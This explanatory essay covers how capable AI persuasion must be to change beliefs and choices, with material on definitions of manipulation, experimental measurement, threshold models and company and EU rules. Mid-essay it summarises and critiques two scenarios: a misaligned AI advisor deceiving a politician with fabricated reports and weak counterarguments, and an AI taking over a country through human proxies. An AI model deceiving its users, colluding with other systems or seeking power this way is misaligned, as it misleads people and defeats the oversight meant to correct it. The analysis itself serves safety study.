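# How capable machine persuasion must be to influence human beliefs and choices

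## Persuasion, manipulation and how their effects are measured

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, as when a doctor convinces a hesitant patient to have an operation or a car dealer convinces a customer to buy. The persuader is the person or system attempting the change, and the target is the person whose belief or choice is at stake. Until recently, all persuasion came from people, either directly or through material they had written or filmed beforehand. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it, can now hold persuasive conversations themselves. Researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of people to measure how much these conversations change their beliefs and choices.

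To influence people, a machine might need a nearly full understanding of the human mind, or it might need to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. It might also need much less, if finding one weakness in an average person's judgement is enough. We can't tell which is right without knowing which kind of influence is meant and how to measure it.

### Where manipulation begins

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat persuasion as an umbrella term that covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts in a way that damages the target's decision-making. They exclude coercion, which works through threats and other irresistible incentives. Real cases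 mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body.

Some writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as its opposite. The broad usage suits measurement better, because an experimenter can see that a person's beliefs or choices changed but usually cannot see whether a reason or a trick changed them.

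Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews the main proposals and finds awkward cases for each. Five criteria come up repeatedly.

Covertness is perhaps the most familiar criterion for manipulation. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level changes what people eat, and few diners notice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who does not notice an influence can neither consent to it nor resist it. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and many people would still call the nagging manipulative. Covertness is also hard to test for, because people may be wrong about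 how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them nudges them towards saying yes.

Deception is easier to recognise, as when a seller falsely says that a flat's walls are dry. Some philosophers broaden the idea to trickery in general, which includes making someone feel guilt or suspicion that the situation does not warrant. This broader idea still does not cover friends who openly press someone to smoke.

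Manipulation can also exploit people's weaknesses. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate. Both figures convey the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of this framing point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

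Harm is clear when a man makes his partner doubt her own memory until she relies on his, but less clear when changing the default on an organ donation form raises registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is present in every attempt at manipulation, because the attempt bypasses the target's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the target. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to, so its prohibition depends mainly on outcomes.

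The remaining criterion is intent. A host who sulks to make a guest stay longer means to produce guilt, while a tired host may produce the same guilt by accident. Intent is harder to establish in machines, and Carroll and colleagues separate it from incentive. In their account, a system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them raises its reward in training. It has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. A video service that trains its recommender on watch time gives it an incentive to draw users into long series, but there is not yet an accepted way to determine whether the recommender has anything like intent.

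A workable definition for machines keeps two of the five criteria. It treats manipulation as persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed a very similar definition in 1978, and he counted pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness of the target. Covertness, harm and intent are still important facts about a case, but one can identify manipulation without proving what a machine intended.

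Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulation in two ways. Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt, a false promise or invented urgency. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or act after the conversation, compared with a baseline group. High propensity did not consistently go with high efficacy, so how often a model uses these cues is a poor guide to how well they work.

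### The persuader as a loop

A persuasion system can be pictured as a four-step loop. The system has some information about the target and says or shows them something. The target replies, clicks, buys or walks away. The system or its builders then use that response to choose better next time.

A billboard does little of the loop beyond showing something. Marketing research has concentrated on the early part of the loop. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework for this part by Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University and Sandra Matz of Columbia University. It covers how a persuader gathers information (surveys, digital traces, chat histories), what kind of information it is (age, past behaviour, values), what message strategy follows from it, and how the message reaches the target. Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known about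 the individual.

A recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video, runs through the whole loop many times a day. In a simple model by Carroll and colleagues, the system takes in the user's state *s* at time *x*, chooses posts *a*, and receives a reward *r*, such as a click. If it maximises only the reward at time *x*, it does best by choosing posts that suit the user's current state. If it maximises the sum of all future rewards, it can also gain by changing the user, because today's posts affect tomorrow's state and some states make clicks easier to earn. This gives the system an incentive to change the user even if no designer intended it.

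A chatbot can adapt each reply to what the target has just written, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the reasons that conversational AI carries a new kind of risk. Developers can also train models on the results of past conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 past conversations to train a model that predicted how far a reply would shift the target's belief. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published only 24 example transcripts, under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. This was partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train persuasive models.

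Capability here means what a system can do to a person who is reading and answering its messages. The effect on a population also depends on how many people use the system, who they are, and what they already believed. If a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only 2% of voters talk to it, the average voter moves by 0.2 points. A weaker chatbot that moves people by 2 points, inside an app that half the voters use, moves the average voter by 1 point. Simon thinks holding people's attention is harder than persuading them. The population also matters. When Akbulut and colleagues tested one model in three countries, the results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States.

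### From two averages to an effect

People change their answers for many reasons unrelated to the persuader, such as thinking carefully about the question for the first time or guessing what the researcher hopes to hear. Researchers who only compared answers before and after a conversation would count these changes as the persuader's effect.

Researchers can isolate the effect of persuasion by randomly assigning some people to a comparison group. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and even traits nobody measured. Many chatbot studies give the comparison group an active control, which is a similar experience without the persuasion. In their tests of AI against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate a policy statement on three scales from 0 to 100 and averaged the three ratings. Some people then chatted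 with a human or AI persuader, while others chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). 1,000 of them are randomly assigned to a persuasive chatbot, and the other 1,000 to a chatbot that talks about cooking.

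| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Cooking chat (active control) | 44 | 46 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is 51 − 46 = 5 percentage points. The full 7-point rise overstates it, because people who only talked about cooking also rose by 2 points.

Another sample of 2,000 people would give a slightly different figure, and the confidence interval indicates how different it might be. If the final answers in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is roughly how far a typical person's answer is from the group's average, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 2.8 to 7.2. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would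 contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

Adjusting for people's first answers narrows the interval, because much of the spread in their final answers was already present in their first ones. If first and final answers correlate at 0.8, the unexplained spread falls from 25 points to 15 and the interval runs from 3.7 to 6.3. The interval does not account for people who did not take part, who may respond quite differently.

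What an effect means can depend on the comparison group and on who drops out. Akbulut and colleagues gave their baseline group one-sided cards to read, so their figures measure how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material. An effect measured against a chat about cooking is a different quantity, and the two should not be ranked together. If stubborn people abandon the persuasive chat more often than the neutral one, the groups are no longer alike at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

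### Five points on a scale and five people in a hundred

An effect of 5 points can occur with different shares of people changing sides, not just 5%. Suppose there are 100 targets, anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, and the control group does not move. Each of the following cases gives an average shift of exactly 5 points.

| What happens to the 100 targets | People who change sides |
|---|---|
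| All of them move from 20 to 25 | 0 |
| Five move from 0 to 100, the rest stay put | 5 |
| Ten move from 25 to 75, the rest stay put | 10 |
| All of them move from 48 to 53 | 100 |

The outcome depends on how far each person stood from the midpoint, a distance that becomes important later as the margin. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

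Studies designed to measure changes of side therefore have to count them separately. Akbulut and colleagues record a "flip" when someone starts on the opposite side of 50 from the chatbot's goal and ends on the same side as the goal. People who began neutral or in agreement can only show a "strengthening". The results are given as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 20% of people flip after reading cards and 30% flip after a chat, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. This could be mistaken for 70% more flips, but the flip rate is only 50% higher after the chat.

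An average effect is measured across everyone, including people who needed no persuading. Suppose that 60% of a control group sign a petition, and 64% of a similar group sign after hearing an appeal. The average effect is 4 percentage points, but only 40% of people would not have signed without the appeal, and it persuaded a tenth of them. That tenth is the persuasion rate, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 to measure the influence of biased news on voters. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) adds a second rate, the share of signers who signed because of the appeal, which here is 4 in 64, or about 6%. Both calculations assume that the appeal put nobody off signing.

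### Opinions, intentions and actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured stated opinions, stated intentions and observed behaviour for real British petitions. People gave their opinion by rating the petition on a scale, and their intention by saying whether they wished to sign it. Those who wished to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and press the button. The observed behaviour was a signature, which the researchers counted only if the person completed every step.

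The boundaries are not always clear. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they would like to consult an adviser about a food supplement, which they could agree to for free, and separately whether they would give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The supplement was fictitious, but participants did not know that, so their choice about the bonus is reasonable evidence of what they would do with small sums of their own money.

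These outcomes are kept separate partly because each step demands more of the target than the one before, and people drop out along the way. Success at one may also be a poor predictor of success at another. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Ranking persuaders by opinion change could therefore give the wrong ranking for predicting what people will do.

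The meaning of a percentage point depends on the outcome being measured. An effect of 5 percentage points on opinion means that the average answer rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. On petitions, it means that 5 more people in every 100 signed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment with professional fundraisers, where people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, it would mean that the average gift rose by 5p.

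## How much capability would be enough

Suppose a company builds a chatbot to get savers to move their money into its investment fund. At a minimum, the chatbot might need one trick that works on them, such as a countdown clock that makes them hurry. It might need to judge investments better than the savers do, so that they take its advice. It might need to be more convincing than an ordinary person who recommends the fund, or more convincing than the best salesperson. At most, it could need the power to make almost anyone hand over their savings, including people who know the fund will ruin them.

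Each of these requirements has supporters. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued at the Senate Commerce Committee's 2019 hearing *Optimizing for Engagement* that exploiting weaknesses is enough. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a case for better judgement, on the grounds that people will believe a system whose advice keeps turning out well. The comparisons with ordinary and exceptional human persuaders appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would test its models for dangerous abilities. Its highest level of persuasion was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in the same year that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it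 was superhuman at general intelligence.

The requirements are only roughly ordered from easy to hard, because a chatbot could meet one without meeting another. It could argue better than a top salesperson and still know less about a saver's tax position than the saver does, or it could make no mistakes about tax and still fail to sell anything.

### Human weaknesses before human strengths

Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that people watching for technology to overwhelm human strengths and take their jobs had missed an earlier moment, when it "hacks human weaknesses". He thought that was all it took to gain control. He traced the idea to performing magic as a child. A magician can fool an astrophysicist without knowing any astrophysics, because the trick works on the spectator's attention, regardless of what the spectator knows. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Harris went further,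 telling MPs that people with PhDs are usually easier to manipulate.

At a talk in April 2019, he accepted that AI might not match humans at their best but said it had become very good at exploiting their weaknesses, according to Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019). Most of his examples require little understanding of people. Pulling down a feed to refresh it works like pulling the lever of a slot machine, because the reward is unpredictable. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. A video recommender is more sophisticated, since it builds a statistical copy of each user from past clicks and viewing and predicts which video would keep that copy watching.

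Features like these can change what people do, so Harris is probably right that a persuader does not have to match human intelligence to influence them. His evidence for "control" is weaker. He cited a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive 70% of the site's traffic, but that figure does not measure persuasion because it has no comparison group.

Card tricks are also an easy case. Few spectators care which card they pick, so a very slight influence can determine their choice. A magician who used the same methods to change how a spectator votes or whom they marry would do much worse.

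### Distance to the threshold

A simple model captures the difference between picking a card and casting a vote. Each person has some level of support for an action and acts once that support passes a threshold. The margin is how much that support still has to rise, so a push of 5 points changes the behaviour of someone whose margin is 3 but not of someone whose margin is 30.

Suppose a charity asks people to help at a food bank for one afternoon. Support for the idea follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the average person is 10 points below the threshold. The share of people who volunteer is

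share who act = 1 − Φ((d − p) / 20)

where *d* is the distance from the average person to the threshold, *p* is the push, and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With no push, the share is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 31%. A push of 5 points raises it to 1 − Φ(0.25), or 40%.

The charity then asks people to help every weekend for a year, and the average person is now 40 points below the threshold. The same 5-point push raises the share who volunteer from 2.3% to 4.0%.

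| Push | One afternoon (average person 10 points below) | Every weekend for a year (average person 40 points below) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 2.3% |
| 5 points | 40% | 4.0% |
| 10 points | 50% | 6.7% |
| 20 points | 69% | 16% |
| 40 points | 93% | 50% |

The 5-point push adds about 9 volunteers per 100 people for the afternoon and fewer than 2 for the year. It persuades 13% of those who would otherwise have refused the afternoon, and under 2% of those who would have refused the year. A press release could truthfully report that the appeal raised year-long volunteering by three-quarters, which sounds more impressive than the 30% rise for the afternoon.

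To move almost anyone, taken here as 99% of people, the charity in the model would need a push of about 57 points for the afternoon and 87 for the year. A persuader that moves opinion by 5 or 10 points falls far short of both, however many people it talks to.

However, the capability required depends heavily on whether the persuader can pick its targets, and it often has some choice about whom to approach and what to ask for. Suppose it needs any one recruit for the year of weekends. If it approaches 200 people who would otherwise refuse, and their margins are independent, a 5-point push has about a 97% chance of winning over at least one of them. If it needs one particular person, picked at random from the same group, the chance is under 2%. Among a million people, the same push would produce about 17,000 extra volunteers.

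A system can also shrink the margin without changing anyone's mind, by making the action easier. A charity that replaces a four-page form with a single button lowers the threshold, so people will sign up even though their support has not changed. This is one reason exploiting a weakness can work so well on small choices. Endless scrolling removes the small effort of asking for the next video without making people like it more.

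In the model, everyone gets the same push, but people with strong views may move less than others or even move the wrong way. Pushes in the model also last until people act, while many real ones fade. The model also uses a bell curve for support, but real support may be distributed differently. If half of a town scores close to 20 on a proposal, the other half scores close to 80, and the threshold is 50, the average score is at the threshold, but a 5-point push changes almost nobody's choice.

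### Better than the average human at what?

People sometimes say that a machine needs only to exceed average human judgement to influence us. This is ambiguous, because "average" could describe the persuader the machine must outperform, the person it must persuade, or the person whose knowledge of the facts it must exceed.

A machine that is more convincing than a typical person would be in the same conversation is plausibly capable enough for many purposes, because ordinary people persuade each other all the time. Friends talk each other into holidays, and scammers without much talent make a living. The machine mainly adds volume. OpenAI reasoned in 2023 that strong persuasion had been rare because it took a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It compared a model of ordinary human persuasiveness to a large,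 very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

In the food bank example, a volunteer who talks to 20 people in an evening and pushes each by 5 points gains about 2 extra helpers for the afternoon. An equally persuasive chatbot that has 100,000 conversations gains about 9,300, though it has to get that many people to talk to it. Average skill also does not help with large margins, since the typical person cannot talk strangers into giving up their weekends. Experiments have compared AI directly with ordinary and expert persuaders, and in text the AI has done better than the experts.

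The ability to overcome an average person's resistance does not set a single threshold for machine persuasion, because each person's resistance depends on the request. Someone may switch toothpaste because of a coupon but keep their religion despite decades of argument from a spouse. Even for one request, persuasion just strong enough to move the average person would move only about half the population. The average person may also matter little, since a fraudster needs only a few people who are easier to fool than average, while a foreign government that wants a treaty may need to persuade one minister who is much more resistant.

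In the remaining version, the machine knows more or judges evidence better than the average person. The magician and the astrophysicist show that this isn't necessary for persuasion. It isn't sufficient either, because someone can know that something is true and still fail to convince others. Doctors know more about vaccines than nearly all their patients, and some patients still refuse to be vaccinated.

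An AI's better judgement could greatly increase its influence if it leads people to stop checking what the AI tells them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a busy politician whose AI system gives excellent advice. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the system falsely tells the politician that a longtime adviser is working against them. The apparent evidence includes the chief of staff's observation that the adviser is often away and an AI-fabricated think-tank report criticising the adviser's record. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the system supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

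The politician in this story has little reason to resist, because most of the advice is true and useful, checking all of it would be slow, and rivals who trust their own systems move faster. When the system lies, the lie looks like everything else it has said. In terms of the model, the politician's own trust already supplies most of the push, so the system has to add only a little. The system needs to be better than this politician at the things the politician no longer checks, which doesn't require it to be cleverer than the average person in general.

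The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The essay argues that they are already adopting it, and cites a January 2026 announcement that the Pentagon would add the chatbot Grok to its network. The second is that people resist beliefs that do not suit them. According to the essay, a system can present most requests as good for the target, for instance by telling a politician that a policy will help with re-election. The third is that somebody will expose the lie. The essay argues that people have often held on to false beliefs while others tried to correct them, as tobacco executives did about smoking, and that the system may control which corrections the politician sees.

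The story is an argument about incentives and isn't backed by measurements. It also depends on pessimistic assumptions, which the essay states: the system is trying to deceive, different AI systems collude, and nobody has put safeguards in place. The outcome could change if a rival system wanted to expose the lie and was able to, or if a rule required the politician to hear the adviser's side before dismissing them. Even under these assumptions, the essay claims only that AI could get most people to do something slightly outside the normal range, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

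### The argument from historical leaders

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online essay, argues that an AI would not need much more persuasive ability than people already have to take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte gained power over nations with human abilities, so an AI with slightly greater abilities should be able to do the same by working through human proxies. It could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. A twentieth-century dictator's power would be enough for the AI's purposes, because such rulers could order their subjects to build whatever they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

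The essay began as a dispute with a friend, who thought that power works like an efficient market, so someone would already have used any easy way to gain it. The friend also thought that people notice strange events, warn each other and push back, whereas a computer can be secure one minute and compromised the next without detecting the change.

One objection to the historical examples is that these leaders were lucky. Lenin, for instance, failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity. The essay argues that an AI can also wait for a crisis, and that AI may cause one by putting many people out of work. It also notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Such deliberate ambition is rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, which suggests that their success was not pure luck.

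This shows that ambition and skill help, but not that they reliably lead to success. Suppose that 10,000 people try to rule their countries and five succeed. All five had the ambition, but the chance of success was still only 1 in 2,000. The essay says that most people with such ambitions fail, and its argument depends on the AI being able to back many candidates. But backing thousands of would-be dictators would be hard to hide, and a dictator who had won might have no further use for the AI.

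The examples also mix persuasion with other kinds of power. Bonaparte had an army, and Lenin had a disciplined party with armed supporters. Their careers show what persuasion can do alongside force and organisation when an old order is collapsing, but they are little evidence of what it could do alone. If the argument works, it also shows something slightly different from its title, namely that an AI would not need to exceed human persuasive ability, which was enough for these men. Any extra ability would mainly make success more likely.

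The essay's more recent evidence is "AI psychosis", a loose name for cases in which people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots. It treats these cases as proof that existing systems can strongly influence some people, while accepting that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average. The cases are a serious harm, but they are weak evidence that an AI can steer people, because someone who comes to believe that he has discovered the secret of the universe has not necessarily done anything a persuader planned. To take over a country, an AI would need its proxies to do particular things in the right order for years.

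The essay also suggests that an AI could persuade one or two heads of AI companies instead of millions of people. These leaders expect good things from AI and are likely to think well of systems they helped to build, and their companies' products write code that runs almost everywhere. Success would then depend on how easily those particular people could be swayed, and they have boards, colleagues and security teams around them.

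Commenters on the essay disagree about how hard it would be to beat the best human persuaders. One suggests that evolution has long rewarded persuasion, unlike mathematics, so people may already be very good at it and AI will overtake them later there than in other fields. Another thinks a system that could accurately simulate its target could test many arguments on the simulation and use the ones that worked. A third objects that words are only part of persuasion. The cult leader Charles Manson, for example, also used drugs and power games to control his followers.

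A slight advantage would matter most where a group decision is close. Suppose 49% of voters support a proposal, with the same spread of support as in the food bank example. The average voter is half a point below the threshold, so a push of one point would turn 49% into 51% and change the result. A persuader far short of superhuman could do this, provided it reached every voter and nobody argued against it.

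Opponents usually do respond. If the other side has an equally good chatbot and shifts the vote back by one point, it returns to 49%. The friend's argument is therefore strong for anything visible enough to provoke a response, such as an election campaign. It is less reassuring when opponents cannot see the influence, or when only one side has the technology. Responding also takes time. A society may learn to recognise a new kind of fraud within two years, but many people will have lost their savings by then.

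### Company and legal thresholds

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels of persuasion. Each except the lowest corresponds fairly closely to one of the requirements.

| Level | What the model's content can do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | None of them |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human-written content, or a conversation with a typical person | Equalling the average human persuader |
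| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Equalling the best human persuaders |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Moving almost anyone to almost anything |

Once safeguards were in place, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. The High level would have been particularly hard to test because OpenAI did not define its benchmark, a "country-wide change agent", and people who change a country usually have followers, money and years of publicity as well as good arguments. Beating champion debaters in a text conversation would therefore not show that a chatbot could change a country.

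A system that could convince a third of people to act against their interests would be extraordinarily dangerous, but it would not reach the Critical level, which required the ability to convince "almost anyone". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review published soon afterwards, welcomed the framework but argued that its Critical thresholds in general were too high.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions.

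OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion fails. The most likely candidates are the last two, because propaganda and fraud existed long before 2021, and a false belief, unlike a death from infection, can sometimes be reversed. This reasoning works reasonably well for a system that persuades like an ordinary person, but badly for one at OpenAI's old Critical level, since nothing available in 2021 could convince nearly everyone to act against their own interest.

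According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures restrict what models and customers may do, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

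Keeping persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might not have guaranteed much either. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version allowed OpenAI to release models it judged high risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the 2025 framework requires and which it merely encourages, and concluded that it does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices.

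OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. The company revised its Model Spec in October, and human agency is now one of the document's five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions, although OpenAI accepted that its current models do not yet fully follow it.

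In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", which calls for a closer look at a model's risks and safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The definition doesn't set a single required level of persuasive skill, because it doesn't compare models with human persuaders. A chatbot that was exceptionally good at selling toothpaste would not qualify, because the stakes would be low, but one no more persuasive than an average person might qualify if it reached enough people close to a dangerous decision.

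The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Harris's requirement. Article 5, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when a system causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and both can cover systems that distort behaviour even if that is not their purpose.

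A system that uses manipulative techniques breaks the law only if it also seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the margin model, this means the push must move the person over the threshold. The law sets no minimum level of intelligence or persuasiveness for the system. A crude countdown clock could violate the law if it led people to sign away their homes, but probably not if it led them to buy an umbrella they didn't need.

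The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation among four risks that companies must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Manipulating a large population could require only a small effect on each person, while manipulating a few decision-makers could require a large one, so the code sets no single level of capability. Companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, and so agreed to assess manipulation in Europe.

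## Why human thinking cannot yet be modelled in full

None of the company or legal thresholds specifies how well a system must understand the people it influences. A machine that could reliably change what people do would seem to need an extremely good model of how they think, since people surprise even their own spouses.

A full model of human thinking would take any person in any situation and give the correct probability of everything that person might believe or choose next. It would have to cover choices as small as lunch and as large as marriage, and work as well in Lagos as in Oslo. It would also have to work in situations designed to mislead, such as a new kind of fraud that is absent from the model's data. Its predictions could still be uncertain. If someone chooses between two restaurants by tossing a coin, the best possible prediction is 50% for each.

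Existing models of human thinking are far from complete. The closest are learner models, statistical models trained on recorded human choices to predict a person's next choice.

### Choices between two gambles

Researchers have tried to model choices between gambles for almost 300 years, partly because a few numbers describe the options completely. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, includes a typical problem. Machine A pays $26 with 95% probability and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 with 95% probability and $23 otherwise. A pays more on average ($24.65, compared with $21.10 for B), but only A can lose money.

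In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues trained machine-learning models on people's choices in 9,831 problems like this one. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. The problems come from a larger collection, for which 14,711 online workers each answered 20 problems five times, according to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024).

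Peterson and colleagues started with a model that made strong assumptions about how people choose between two gambles, then relaxed them. The best model in which people value money subjectively but take probabilities at face value predicted the majority's choice in 81.4% of problems. Letting people distort the probabilities as well raised this to 82.3%. A neural network that could use all the information about both gambles at once reached 84.8%.

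The largest improvement came when the researchers let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Context therefore matters even in a choice between two options described by a few numbers. An ordinary purchase involves much more context, including the shop, the friend who came along and the news that morning, and nobody has a complete list of the factors that affect the choice.

The best network still failed to predict the majority's choice in about 15% of problems. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because each problem had only about 17 responses on average, and chance can decide the majority when people are almost evenly split. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success with simple two-player games. Its network predicted over 90,000 decisions in more than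 2,400 games better than the leading theories did, but only for people's first move in each game.

### A crowd and one person in it

These figures describe what most people in a group chose, which is much easier to predict than what one person will choose. If 70% of a café's customers order coffee, a forecast that 700 of the next 1,000 will do so typically misses by about 15 people, or 1.5 percentage points, because unexpected orders in each direction mostly cancel out. But a forecast that the next customer will order coffee is wrong 30% of the time.

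*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) found a gap between predicting group and individual behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. The study used 8,257 records of nine rounds each. A tiny network, with two layers of five artificial neurons, matched the group's rate of cooperation almost perfectly. It forecast individual sequences of moves better than rival methods did, but still had a mean squared error of 0.12, where zero is a perfect forecast.

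Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) organised a forecasting contest, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, in which 20 models predicted how a group would choose in 60 new gambling problems. The winning model predicted a new person's choice about as well as the average choice of 24 other people facing the same problem. Psychological theory was still useful, since a model with no machine learning came second and the only entry with no psychological theory came sixteenth. But the winner made the same forecast for everyone who faced a given problem, so it could not distinguish a cautious person from a reckless one.

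Fitting a model to each person helps a little. Peterson and colleagues fitted one of their models to individual participants and got a mean squared error of 0.058 on choices not used in the fitting, compared with 0.063 for a standard theory fitted in the same way. The square root of 0.058 is about 0.24, which is still a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

People differ in how they learn as well as in what they like. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people press one of two buttons to win snacks. Some had depression, some had bipolar disorder and the rest had neither. After winning a snack, healthy people and people with depression became less likely to press the same button again, while people with bipolar disorder showed no clear change. Standard learning models predict that people will become more likely to press it, because in those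 models a reward always makes an action more attractive. A neural network trained on the other members of a person's group predicted that person's choices better than the standard models did.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that when a model fails to predict a choice, the cause could be randomness in the person or a mechanism missing from the model, and it is typically unclear which.

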